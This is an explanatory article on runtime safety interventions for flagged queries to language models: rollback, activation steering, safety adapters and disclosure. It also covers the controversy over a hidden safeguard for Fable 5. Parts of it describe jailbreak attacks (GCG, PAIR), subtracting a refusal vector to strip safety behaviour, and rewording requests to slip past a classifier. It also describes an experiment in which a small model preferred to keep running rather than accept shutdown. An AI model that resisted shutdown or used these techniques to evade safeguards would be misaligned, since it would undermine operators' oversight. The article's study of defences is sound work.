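Operators can also use prompt changes to make answers worse, as Anthropic planned to do for requests about frontier AI development before it switched to fallback. An instruction to be less helpful harms a wrongly flagged researcher more than an instruction to be careful does, especially if the researcher doesn't know about it.

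A help notice is milder still. The model answers as usual, and the app displays a message alongside, such as a crisis line number when someone mentions suicide. Because a false alarm only briefly distracts the user, an operator can show the notice on fairly weak evidence, though repeated notices may irritate someone writing a novel or a school essay about suicide.

The notice helps only if the user acts on it. It doesn't correct a bad answer from the model or stop a person who wants help with an attack. In a conversation about self-harm, an operator may want to show the notice early, then add an instruction to the prompt if the danger becomes clearer. This would let the system respond more strongly without ending the conversation.

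### Correcting an answer while the model writes it

A system can also keep the good part of an answer and replace only the part that becomes harmful. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Alibaba. In their main experiments, the system works as follows:

1. It hides the most recent 40 tokens of the answer from the user in a buffer, and displays everything before them.
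2. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model reads the query and the whole answer so far, including the hidden part.
3. If the guard judges the answer unsafe, the system deletes the 40 hidden tokens and returns the main model to its state before it wrote them.
4. The main model writes a new passage with an intervention that should make it safer.
5. The guard checks again, and the system repeats the process up to five times if necessary.

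One such intervention is contrastive decoding. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and higher-scoring tokens are more likely to appear. The researchers subtracted the scores of a second model, an uncensored version of Qwen that they had instructed to behave unsafely:

new score = main model's score − α × unsafe model's score

Contrastive decoding makes the main model less likely to produce tokens to which the unsafe model assigns high probability. When it was applied to every query, raising its strength, α, from 0 to 1 reduced the harmful response rate from 12.28% to 6.55%. But the quality score for answers that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero, which is a strong reason to apply the method only to queries that need it.

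Hu and colleagues got much better results when they used it only after a rollback. They also tried ARGS decoding, which uses the guard model's scores to steer token choice, and their own method, introspection. In introspection, the system shows the main model its unsafe answer and asks for a brief self-criticism that starts with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The self-criticism fills the buffer, and the model continues from there.

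| Intervention after a rollback | Harmful answers | Quality score | Average wait (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the model simply tries again | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Contrastive decoding, α = 1 | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| ARGS decoding, strongest setting | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Request for self-criticism only | 5.79% | 54.72 | 58.26 |
| Apologetic opening only | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.24 |
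| Introspection, with both | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

A separate classifier judged whether answers were harmful. The quality score is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the answer to its own. Introspection more than halved the harmful answers compared with trying again, and lowered quality by only about 2.4 points. The request for self-criticism alone achieved much of this, so the experiment also supports adding instructions after a flag.

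The wait figures include the first 40 tokens, which the system must collect before displaying anything, and another 40 for each new attempt. An average wait of 57 tokens therefore means about 0.43 new attempts per answer. Most users would notice only the initial delay, but someone whose answer needed all five new attempts would wait for 240 tokens. The guard checks a 1,000-token answer 50 times and, unless it can reuse its earlier work, processes about 25,500 tokens of answer text.

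The researchers tried two ways of making the system safer, both of which lengthened the wait. With a 20-token buffer, allowing more attempts soon stopped helping, and the harmful response rate levelled off near 4.5%. Larger buffers worked better, probably because the system could delete more of the passage that led up to the harmful part. The researchers report a rate of about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens. Quality fell gradually with both approaches.

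That 1% rate should be read with some caution. The largest buffer tested held 60 tokens, and the system was allowed only one new attempt. By the paper's definition, the longest possible wait was then 120 tokens, so the average could reach 120 only if the system rolled back every answer. If it did, the low rate came from intervening on harmless answers too, and the method was largely no longer targeted.

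A faster variant of the system intervenes only once. It checks the answer until the guard first flags it, then rolls back and applies the intervention to everything that follows without further checks. With contrastive decoding, this reduced the average wait to about 40 tokens at every strength. Compared with the full system, harmful answers rose from 7.32% to 9.57% at α = 0.75 but fell from 4.57% to 3.54% at α = 1. The quality score also fell at α = 1, from 49.63 to 45.41.

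The average understates how much this variant could reduce the quality of a wrongly flagged answer, because it includes answers that the guard never flagged, which keep their normal quality. After a false alarm, the variant generates the rest of the answer with the same contrastive decoding that nearly destroyed quality when the researchers applied it everywhere. The full system does less damage after a false alarm because it limits the intervention to short passages.

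CARE still depends on the guard. If the guard misses a harmful passage, the user receives it, and if the guard detects it only after more than 40 tokens, some of it is already on the screen. The researchers describe the process as invisible to users, but introspection puts an apology into the answer, which readers may well notice. The researchers tested one model on one set of prompts, BeaverTails, and did not test CARE against deliberate attacks. The results are good evidence for correcting answers selectively, but they don't show that CARE could protect a model as capable as Fable 5 against a skilled attacker.

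The actions differ in what they prevent, what they cost harmless users and how they fail:

| Action | What it prevents | Cost to a wrongly flagged user | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Any further help from the selected model | No answer, and sometimes a charge | The attacker rephrases the request or asks another model |
| Account-level rerouting | Help from the stronger model across all conversations | Weaker answers to unrelated requests | The attacker opens another account |
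| Fallback | Help that only the stronger model can give | A weaker answer, often for the rest of the conversation | The weaker model is capable enough, or the flag comes too late |
| Rollback and regeneration | Harmful passages that the guard catches in time | A delay and a somewhat altered answer | The guard misses the passage, or new attempts are still harmful |
| Added instruction | Harm that the model avoids when told to | An overly cautious answer | The model ignores the instruction or a jailbreak defeats it |
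| Help notice | Some harm to users who then seek help | A brief distraction | The user ignores the notice |

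## Changing the model itself for a flagged query

An operator can also have the same model answer a flagged query but alter it temporarily. The operator can push the model's activations in a chosen direction or switch on a small trained addition to the weights, and the next user still gets the ordinary model. Anthropic's first plan for requests about frontier AI development included both methods, which would have made Fable 5 less useful for that work. Most research instead aims to make a model refuse harmful requests that it would otherwise answer.

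### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of activations for every token, often several thousand numbers long. Some kinds of behaviour, including refusal, correspond roughly to directions in this space. An activation probe measures how far the activations already lie along a direction, while a steering vector pushes them further along it:

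h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. An α that is too small leaves the answer unchanged, and one that is too large makes the model write nonsense.

To find v, researchers compare examples that differ mainly in the behaviour they want to control. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, took 100 ordinary instructions, such as a request to explain dark matter. They followed each with typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a willing answer ("Sure! Let me"), which gave them 10,000 contrasting pairs. They recorded the model's activations over these openings and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction in which data vary most. Since the two halves of a pair share the same instruction, this direction mostly separates refusing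 from complying. A simpler method subtracts one average from another:

v = average activations when refusing − average activations when complying

Neither method trains the model. Finding the right layers and strength takes the most time, but most of the experiments Lee and colleagues report take less than an hour to repeat.

### Why steering every query damages ordinary answers

When Lee and colleagues applied a refusal vector to every query, one small model refused to name two countries that use the euro. An operator would notice such a refusal quickly, but steering can also make a model worse at questions it still answers, which is harder to notice.

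O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this damage on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of "features", nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Ideally, each feature stands for a recognisable concept. Researchers can push the model towards a concept by fixing its feature at a high value before the reconstruction.

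The researchers asked Phi-3 Mini how to make a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 features that were active for at least two tokens of its refusal. They then tried each feature on 250 prompts and kept the one that increased refusals of harmful prompts the most. The table compares steering with this feature on no prompts, on all prompts, and only on prompts that a classifier flagged:

| When the researchers steered | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Correct answers on MMLU | Correct answers on GSM8K |
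|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Always | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Only on flagged prompts | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and GSM8K contains school maths problems. Guessing would give about 25% on MMLU, so constant steering removed most of the model's ability on that test. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the test answers. The steered model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other.

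The autoencoder itself did little harm, since scores stayed close to normal when the researchers used it without fixing any feature's value. The damage also wasn't specific to refusal. Amplifying a feature for philosophy also lowered the model's test scores, and in one answer the model named Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A strong push along one direction apparently disturbs unrelated computations, but the researchers could not explain how.

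Gentler steering does less damage. O'Brien and colleagues tried a moderate setting with two refusal features against GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 53.8% to 8.0%, while the MMLU score fell by less than five points. However, the researchers had optimized the strings against the unsteered model, so an attacker who could optimize against the steered one might do better. Moderate steering did little against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until it works, lowering the average success rate only from 91.4% to 82.0%. The stronger setting that caused the damage in the table lowered it to 10.0%.

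In conversations that led the model gradually towards a harmful request, a plain safety instruction in the system prompt reduced the attacker's success rate from 55.9% to 29.4%, slightly more than strong steering, which reduced it to 32.6%. The instruction barely affected the MMLU score, but it tripled the refusal rate for harmless prompts to 18.1%.

### Steering only after a classifier fires

For the conditional version in the table's last row, O'Brien and colleagues used a separate language model with seven billion weights to classify prompts. If it classified a prompt as safe, Phi-3 Mini ran normally, without the autoencoder. This avoided nearly all the damage to harmless queries, but the system refused fewer harmful prompts than with constant steering. The researchers attribute the gap to harmful prompts the classifier missed.

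Constant steering raised refusals of harmful prompts by 37.7 percentage points and conditional steering by 27.6, or 73% as much. If the prompts the classifier missed were otherwise typical, it flagged roughly 73% of the harmful prompts. It might flag fewer in deployment, because the test prompts came from the same project as the classifier and the researchers didn't design attacks against it.

It's unclear why an operator that only wants a refusal should steer the model. Once the classifier has flagged a prompt, the operator can block it, which always works, whereas the steered model still failed to refuse 4% of harmful prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering on borderline prompts, where the classifier is uncertain. This seems more promising, because the model could be more cautious but still able to answer. But they didn't test it, and their steered model refused most harmless prompts,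 so an operator would have to steer less strongly.

### A detector made from the same activations

Lee and colleagues' method, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), needs no separate classifier. The main model's own activations determine whether the system steers. To make a model refuse harmful requests, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They had a language model write 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories, or 4,050 in total, and paired each with a harmless instruction from a public collection called Alpaca.
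2. They recorded the target model's average activations over each prompt and extracted the direction that best distinguished the two groups. This is the condition vector, c, and each layer has its own.
3. They searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones.
4. They computed a refusal vector, v, from the pairs of refusing and willing openings. They call this the behaviour vector.
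5. For each new query, the system compares the activations at the chosen layer with c. If the result falls on the harmful side of the threshold, the system adds the behaviour vector while the model writes the rest of its answer. Otherwise it changes nothing.

The complete rule is:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj h)) × αv

The projection, proj h, is the part of the activations that lies along the condition vector:

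proj h = ((h · c) / (c · c)) × c

The function sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

sim(h, g) = (h · g) / (|h| |g|)

The function f returns 1 if the similarity is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. For example, if h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 9 / (5 × 3), or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would steer. In practice, Lee and colleagues squeeze large values in the projection to make the results more predictable.

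Principal component analysis finds a direction along which the prompts differ, but it doesn't identify which end is harmful, so harmful prompts may have high or low similarity to that direction. The search therefore also has to determine whether to steer above or below the threshold. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the best rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

The researchers tested seven models on 500 harmless and 450 harmful prompts that they hadn't used to build the vectors. Refusals of harmful prompts rose in all seven, while refusals of harmless ones changed little. For three of the models, the results were:

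| Model | Harmful prompts refused before | Harmful prompts refused with CAST | Harmless prompts refused before | Harmless prompts refused with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 2 Chat, which had extensive safety training, refused 88.4% of the same harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. The intervention's result is good for a method that doesn't train the model.

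This result is less good for a deployed system. In the earlier hypothetical example of a million queries, 100 of them harmful, the steered Qwen model would correctly refuse about 91 harmful queries and wrongly refuse about 22,000 harmless ones. Lee and colleagues chose their thresholds to maximize the F1 score on data that were half harmful, which puts too little weight on false alarms when harm is rare. The test was also fairly easy because its harmless prompts came from Alpaca, like those the researchers used for training.

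CAST had no difficulty with the kind of harmless query it was built on, but it can fail completely on other kinds. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it for two newer models in *ALTSTEER*, using CAST's own search procedure. Many maths questions landed on the harmful side of the threshold, and the share of GSM8K problems solved fell from 74.6% to 0.4% on Llama 3.1 and from 82.9% to 1.1% on Qwen2.5. Kwon and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and a developer could probably have avoided the failure by including maths among the harmless examples. But a developer can't include every kind of harmless query that users will send.

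CAST lets an operator write fairly specific rules. Lee and colleagues built separate condition vectors for hate speech, sexual content, crime planning, legal opinions and health advice, and combined them into rules such as "refuse if the prompt is about hate speech or asks for a legal opinion". They also reversed the condition to make a model refuse everything outside one subject, which would suit a health assistant. This worked better for subjects that differ clearly from the rest. For example, a model restricted to hate speech refused other requests more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions.

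Subtracting the refusal vector stopped a model from refusing in a chosen category. A company could use this to correct over-refusal. Anyone who can run the model on their own hardware could also use it to remove safety behaviour, although they could already do that by retraining the model.

### Adjusting the push to the query

CAST either adds the whole behaviour vector or does nothing, so it steers a harmless query flagged by mistake as strongly as a harmful one. Later methods are designed to limit the effect on harmless queries. AdaSteer varies the steering strength, α, according to how harmful the query appears and how strongly the model's activations already point towards refusal. SafeSwitch checks the model's internal states with a trained prober and switches on refusal only when the prober detects a risk.

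AlphaSteer avoids an explicit decision about each query. According to Kwon and colleagues, it learns a push that depends on the input, under what mathematicians call a null-space constraint. The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that the matrix turns into zero. Steering of this kind multiplies the activations by a matrix M, instead of adding a fixed vector:

h′ = h + λMh

Suppose that the columns of a matrix H are the activations from many harmless queries. The constraint is:

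MH = 0

The push Mh is then zero for each of those queries, and for any query whose activations are a weighted sum of theirs, so the model answers them exactly as before. For harmful queries, the developer wants Mh to be close to a refusal vector. One way to get such a matrix is to write it as:

M = W(I − UUᵀ)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the harmless activations. The part in brackets removes any component in these directions, and W, which the developer can train freely, turns what remains into a push towards refusal.

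For example, a model might have only two activations, the second of which is always zero for harmless queries. For a harmless query with activations (3, 0), the removal leaves (0, 0), so the push is zero. For a harmful query with activations (3, 2), the removal leaves (0, 2), which W turns into a push.

This is elegant because it protects harmless queries without a threshold, but the protection is exact only for combinations of the activations that the developer collected. If a new kind of harmless query produces activations in other directions, the model may still refuse it. Harmless activations in a real model also vary at least slightly in very many directions. If U covered all of them, almost no directions would be left for W, so the developer has to ignore the smaller variations and accept a small push on harmless queries.

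Kwon and colleagues compared several of these methods with their own, AltSteer, on Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights and Qwen2.5 with seven billion. They didn't include AlphaSteer. XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program, and JailbreakBench contains harmful requests. Each cell gives the result for Llama first and Qwen second:

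| Method | JailbreakBench requests refused | XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93% / 95% | 93.6% / 96.8% | 74.6% / 82.9% |
| CAST | 100% / 100% | 87.6% / 93.2% | 0.4% / 1.1% |
| AdaSteer | 96% / 71% | 94.4% / 90.4% | 71.8% / 7.4% |
| SafeSwitch | 100% / 100% | 78.8% / 74.4% | 73.8% / 82.1% |
| AltSteer | 92% / 93% | 93.6% / 95.2% | 74.3% / 83.2% |

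AdaSteer worked well on Llama but badly on Qwen, where it ruined the model's maths ability and made it refuse fewer harmful requests. SafeSwitch refused every JailbreakBench request and left maths ability almost intact, but it also refused many harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Kwon and colleagues ran all the methods themselves and may have tuned their own more carefully, so the differences between methods are less certain than the differences between models. An operator can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another.

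### Steering towards a more useful refusal

AltSteer hardly changes how often the models refuse. It is meant to improve their refusals, which can also explain the problem and suggest something safe. For example, someone who asks how to get revenge on a colleague could get advice about making a complaint.

AltSteer's detector measures whether the model already leans towards refusing the query, instead of whether the query is harmful. Kwon and colleagues first computed a refusal vector for each layer by comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. Because all the prompts were harmful, the difference should mainly reflect refusal. For a new query, the system averages the cosine similarity between activations and refusal vector over all L layers:

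score = (1/L) × Σ cos(h, v_refusal)

AltSteer steers the model if the score is above zero. This detector seems a poor choice against jailbreaks, because a successful jailbreak keeps the model from leaning towards a refusal and so may keep the score below zero. It is better suited to AltSteer's actual purpose, which only requires the system to recognize when a refusal is coming and improve the refusal.

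On Llama, the detector flagged 76.5% of harmful test prompts with a precision of 95.9%. One alternative detector that the researchers tried on Qwen flagged every prompt. Its precision was 39.4%, so 39.4% of the test prompts must have been harmful. If the Llama test used the same mix, the Llama detector wrongly flagged about 2.1% of harmless prompts. AltSteer's scores on maths and XSTest were almost unchanged, so a false alarm probably matters less than it does with CAST.

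When the detector flags a query, AltSteer uses the refusal vector and a second vector that captures the difference between bare refusals and refusals that give a reason and a safe alternative. The researchers obtained the second vector by giving the model different instructions for the same harmful prompts. They then removed the part of it that pointed in the refusal direction, so that they could control the two vectors separately.

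The push towards refusal is strongest at the start and then fades, while the push towards an alternative grows. At token i of an answer that can have up to T tokens, the strengths are:

refusal strength = a × (1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = b × (1 + √(i/T))

For Llama, Kwon and colleagues set a to 1.5, b to 1.0 and T to 512. The refusal strength therefore starts at 1.5, falls to 0.75 after 128 tokens and reaches zero after 512, while the alternative strength rises from 1.0 to 1.5 and then 2.0 at the same points.

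On four sets of harmful prompts, steering raised the share of Llama's answers that offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. But 18.0% of the answers with an alternative also contained something unsafe, compared with 8.6% without steering. As a share of all answers, those that combined an alternative with unsafe content rose from about 2% to about 13%. That increase would be unacceptable for requests about weapons, where a bare refusal does little harm to anyone with good intentions.

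Steering only towards alternatives was worse. Of the answers that offered an alternative, 24.9% contained unsafe content, so the early push towards refusal does help. AltSteer did not help overall on Qwen, which already offered alternatives in most of its refusals. The share of answers with a safe alternative fell slightly, from 84.3% to 83.1%.

Kwon and colleagues concede that detecting bare refusals and rewriting them may produce better answers than AltSteer. This requires generating some answers twice, while AltSteer generates each answer once. An operator that has enough computing power for a second attempt can also have another classifier check it before the user reads it.

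### Checking the effect before using it

The methods so far steer the model and accept whatever it writes. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) tested a system that checks the effect of steering before accepting it. The model had to choose between accepting a simulated shutdown and continuing to run. If a detector recognized a shutdown scenario and the model preferred to continue, the system tried up to five steering strengths, from weakest to strongest. It used the first that changed the choice without making the model much less likely to give a valid answer. If none did, it kept the original answer.

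On 192 new scenarios, half of them about shutdown, the detector caught 75% of the shutdown scenarios and raised eight false alarms, none of which changed the model's final choice. But the steering had very little effect. Davaripour presented each scenario twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, and the system changed the model's choice in only two scenarios, each time in only one of the two orders.

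This kind of check is easy when the model picks one of two options, because the system can read the result from the probabilities of two tokens. For a long answer, the operator would need another model to judge the result, and each failed attempt would lengthen the wait, as happens when a system rolls back an answer and retries.

### Switching to different weights

An operator can also change a model's weights for one query. It doesn't need a complete second model to do this. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the developer leaves the original weights alone and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them:

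W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The operator can therefore keep an adapter this small in memory and add it only when a query needs it.

*Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* (Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues, 2025) describes an adapter trained to make Mistral-7B, a small open model, respond safely to harmful prompts, about half of which used jailbreaks. When the adapter was always on, the share of unsafe answers fell from 50% to 3%, but the model did worse on a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test. Applying the adapter at partial strength gradually reduced both effects, and no setting gave the full safety benefit without a loss of knowledge. The researchers therefore propose using the adapter only for prompts that a detector flags.

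They compared several detectors on the harmful prompts and on the knowledge questions, which a detector should never flag:

| Detector | Harmful prompts flagged | Knowledge questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56% | 1% |
| Mistral, instructed to classify prompts | 84% | 2% |
| Small classifier reading the last token's activations | 87% | 1% |
| Larger classifier reading every token's activations | 95% | 15% |

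Mistral classified 84% of the harmful prompts as unsafe when asked whether they were safe, yet it gave unsafe answers to half of them when it had to respond. It seems to have the information needed to refuse but doesn't use it when responding. This also explains why a small classifier can do so well using only the last token's activations.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested the adapter and the detectors separately, but not together. If the small classifier flags 87% of harmful prompts and the adapter reduces unsafe answers to 3% on those, the combined system would give unsafe answers to about 9% of all harmful prompts:

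0.87 × 3% + 0.13 × 50% = 9.1%

This assumes that Mistral answers half of the missed prompts unsafely, as it does on average. If it answered all of them unsafely, the total would be nearly 16%. A false-positive rate of 1% on exam questions is also weak evidence of the rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

An adapter can change behaviour in more complicated ways than a single direction can, because the developer trains it on complete answers. It also takes more preparation, since the developer needs those answers and must retrain the adapter to change the behaviour. If the system adds the adapter partway through a long conversation, it has already processed the earlier text with the original weights, so it must either process that text again or combine results from two versions of the model.

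### Weakening a deployed model

All the results so far come from experiments on open models with at most 32 billion weights, and most of the models were much smaller. Fable 5 is the only deployed model for which a company has described such changes. Anthropic originally meant to weaken it for frontier AI development, including chip design. An operator can easily see whether a model has refused a request, but to tell whether an answer is somewhat worse, the operator has to compare it with the unmodified model's answer.

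Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the system card to say that these requests now went to an Opus model instead.

Developers normally test a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as they intend, before release, but steering or an adapter may change its behaviour in ways those tests didn't cover. When O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini towards refusal, its maths got worse, and a change meant to weaken a model's ability at chip design could just as easily affect its honesty or caution. The operator would have to repeat its safety tests with the changes switched on. Fallback avoids this because Opus 4.8 answers in a form that Anthropic had already tested and released. Anthropic deleted a footnote about the alignment of models under the original safeguards because it no longer applied.

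Anthropic also kept a section in the system card on model welfare concerns about the original safeguards, while making clear that these concerns don't apply to the new ones. Nobody knows whether any current AI model has experiences or interests that matter morally. If one does, it might matter whether the operator stops it from answering or lets it keep working while interfering with its reasoning. Blocking and fallback don't interfere with a model's reasoning, because any model that answers is unmodified.

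Steering a model would make its welfare difficult to investigate. Anthropic interviews its models about their circumstances and uses probes to look for signs of emotion in their activations. Mythos 5's responses showed unusual scepticism about its own reports and included repeated requests for the company to check them against its internal states. Steering changes those states directly and can also change the model's self-reports, so neither the interviews nor the probes would give independent evidence of the unaltered model's welfare.

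## Whether to tell the user

Users can tell when a model refuses, but they may not notice when it answers less well than it could. An operator that weakens answers or switches models therefore has to decide whether to tell them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both intervened without telling users at the time, and angered many of their customers.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

On page 13 of Fable 5's 319-page system card, Anthropic announced that it would make the model's answers to requests about frontier AI development less useful without telling the user. Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would rewrite the prompt, use steering vectors or apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). In the other targeted fields, users would see that a weaker model had taken over. Willison (2026) preserved the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

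Anthropic estimated that the intervention would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could have been large. If together they sent 0.1% of all traffic, Anthropic would have weakened roughly 30% of their answers. If they sent 1%, which is plausible for companies that build AI, it would have weakened about 3%.

Anthropic had specifically ruled out fallback to another model for requests covered by the safeguard, though some journalists described it as a quiet switch to a weaker model, as in Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. A user who checked which model had answered would have correctly seen Fable 5.

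Weakening a model can also have side effects that users notice but can't explain. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with signs of apparent distress. The company says the version it launched did not increase these signs. If a hidden safeguard caused such failures, users would probably mistake them for an ordinary bug.

### The objections and the reversal

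Critics responded within hours of the launch on 9 June. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects many of their posts. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. Some critics already distrusted Anthropic because it had quietly changed Claude Code earlier in the year, which developers said had made the tool worse.

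According to Understanding AI, critics also feared that the restrictions would prevent academics from benchmarking Fable 5 or using it for public-interest research. If a model does badly on a test of AI engineering, the tester needs to know whether the model lacks the ability or the operator has weakened it.

A visible fallback makes test results easier to interpret. In Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming and other computer tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of the trials, which probably explains much of the gap. If the safeguard had been hidden, an outside tester would have seen the lower score without knowing about the fallbacks.

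Other critics objected to the restriction whether or not Anthropic disclosed it. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. In his view, this would advance the frontier anyway and concentrate power. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar objection even to the visible version of the restriction, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing products.

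Anthropic clearly had a commercial interest in the restriction, and it had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month. The company told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that terms against building competing systems are standard in the industry. It also cited national security, saying it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimize their AI chips. Both motives support much the same restriction, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Hiding the individual interventions made the suspicion of a commercial motive harder to answer, because nobody outside the company could check whose work was being weakened.

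Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. The next day, Anthropic revised the system card. The new policy kept the restriction, so it did not satisfy Howard, but it met the demand that users should know when it affects them.

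### Whether secrecy makes a safeguard more precise

Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement on X, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let the company launch quickly with few false positives.

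The argument for not telling the user is sound but incomplete. Suppose someone wants help designing an AI chip, and the system tells him whenever it flags a query. He can describe the chip as a graphics processor, see whether the notice disappears, and keep changing the wording until it does. To stop him, the developer has to flag the disguised versions too, which look like harmless questions about graphics processors. If the system never tells him about a flag, he doesn't know which wording worked, so the developer can flag fewer harmless questions.

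But he can still find out by comparing the quality of the answers. Suppose the full model solves a programming task 60% of the time and the weakened model solves it 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, he would need about 97 attempts with each of two wordings, compared with one attempt per wording if the safeguard were visible.

Secrecy therefore makes probing much more expensive, but a company that builds frontier models could easily afford 200 attempts, and it probably already has automated tests for the code it wants. Academics and small companies would find the comparison harder. This is a serious weakness because Anthropic had justified the safeguard as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms, and some of those developers would also be the best equipped to detect it. They also knew to look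 for it, since Anthropic had announced it in the system card.

Secrecy may have another advantage, which Anthropic did not mention in its statement. A competitor that gets a refusal can immediately try another model, whereas one that gets subtly bad advice may waste weeks on it. But a university researcher flagged by mistake may also waste weeks. She might conclude that a training method doesn't work when the real problem is the code that Fable 5 wrote for her.

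The number of false positives also leaves out the effect on people whom the system never flags. Anyone who asks a hidden system about machine learning has to wonder whether a disappointing answer is deliberate. With invented numbers, suppose that in 100,000 queries a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 30 answers, while a visible one wrongly flags 300, and that each mistake costs the user one unit. If 2,000 of the queries are about machine learning, and doubt costs each of those users d units, hiding is worse when:

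30 + 2,000d > 300

This is true if d is greater than 0.135. A tenfold improvement in precision can therefore do more harm than good if users have to spend even a little time checking whether they can trust an answer. Nobody has measured how much this doubt harms users, but the speed and strength of the reaction suggest that Anthropic had underestimated it.

After the reversal, an Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. An increase would follow from the company's argument, but Anthropic hasn't published a false-positive rate for either version, so outsiders can't check whether the visible safeguard was broader.

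By September, at least, the visible safeguard seems to have become fairly precise. Anthropic now lists frontier AI development among the three categories with its lowest false-positive rates. Making the safeguard visible therefore didn't prevent the company from narrowing it, although Anthropic may have needed those months to do so, and its original argument was partly about launching quickly. The evidence is also limited because Anthropic's developer guide refers to low "volumes" of false positives, which could simply reflect how few people ask about frontier AI development.

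Charging for refusals, as Anthropic now does in those three categories, also discourages probing without hiding anything. Users know about the charge and can see what triggered it.

### How users discover mistakes

Users can report a false alarm only if they know it happened. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, found that sending "Hello" to Fable 5 led to a safety intervention. According to The Register, Claude Code had recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session on his account. A greeting is harmless, so something else in the input probably triggered the classifier. Claude Code's records let Famulare show that the problem was real and recurring.

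With the original safeguard for frontier AI development, he would have had no specific event to report. He might have noticed that the answers were poor, but models often give poor answers for other reasons. Support staff would also have had trouble identifying the cause unless they could see the hidden flag.

An operator can look for hidden false positives by reviewing a sample of flagged conversations, as Anthropic could with the 30 days of traffic it stores. But a reviewer reading a request for faster training code may not know whether it comes from a competing company or a hospital. The user knows and can explain this in a report. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and says these reports help it narrow its safeguards.

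Public complaints may also help get mistakes fixed. Fable 5 wrongly flagged the question "What is protein?" from Understanding AI's journalist, but it answered normally when he repeated the question soon afterward, though complaints may not have caused the fix. Visible mistakes are easy for journalists to publicize and for a company to reproduce, while hidden ones could continue for months, especially if they affected only a few specialists.

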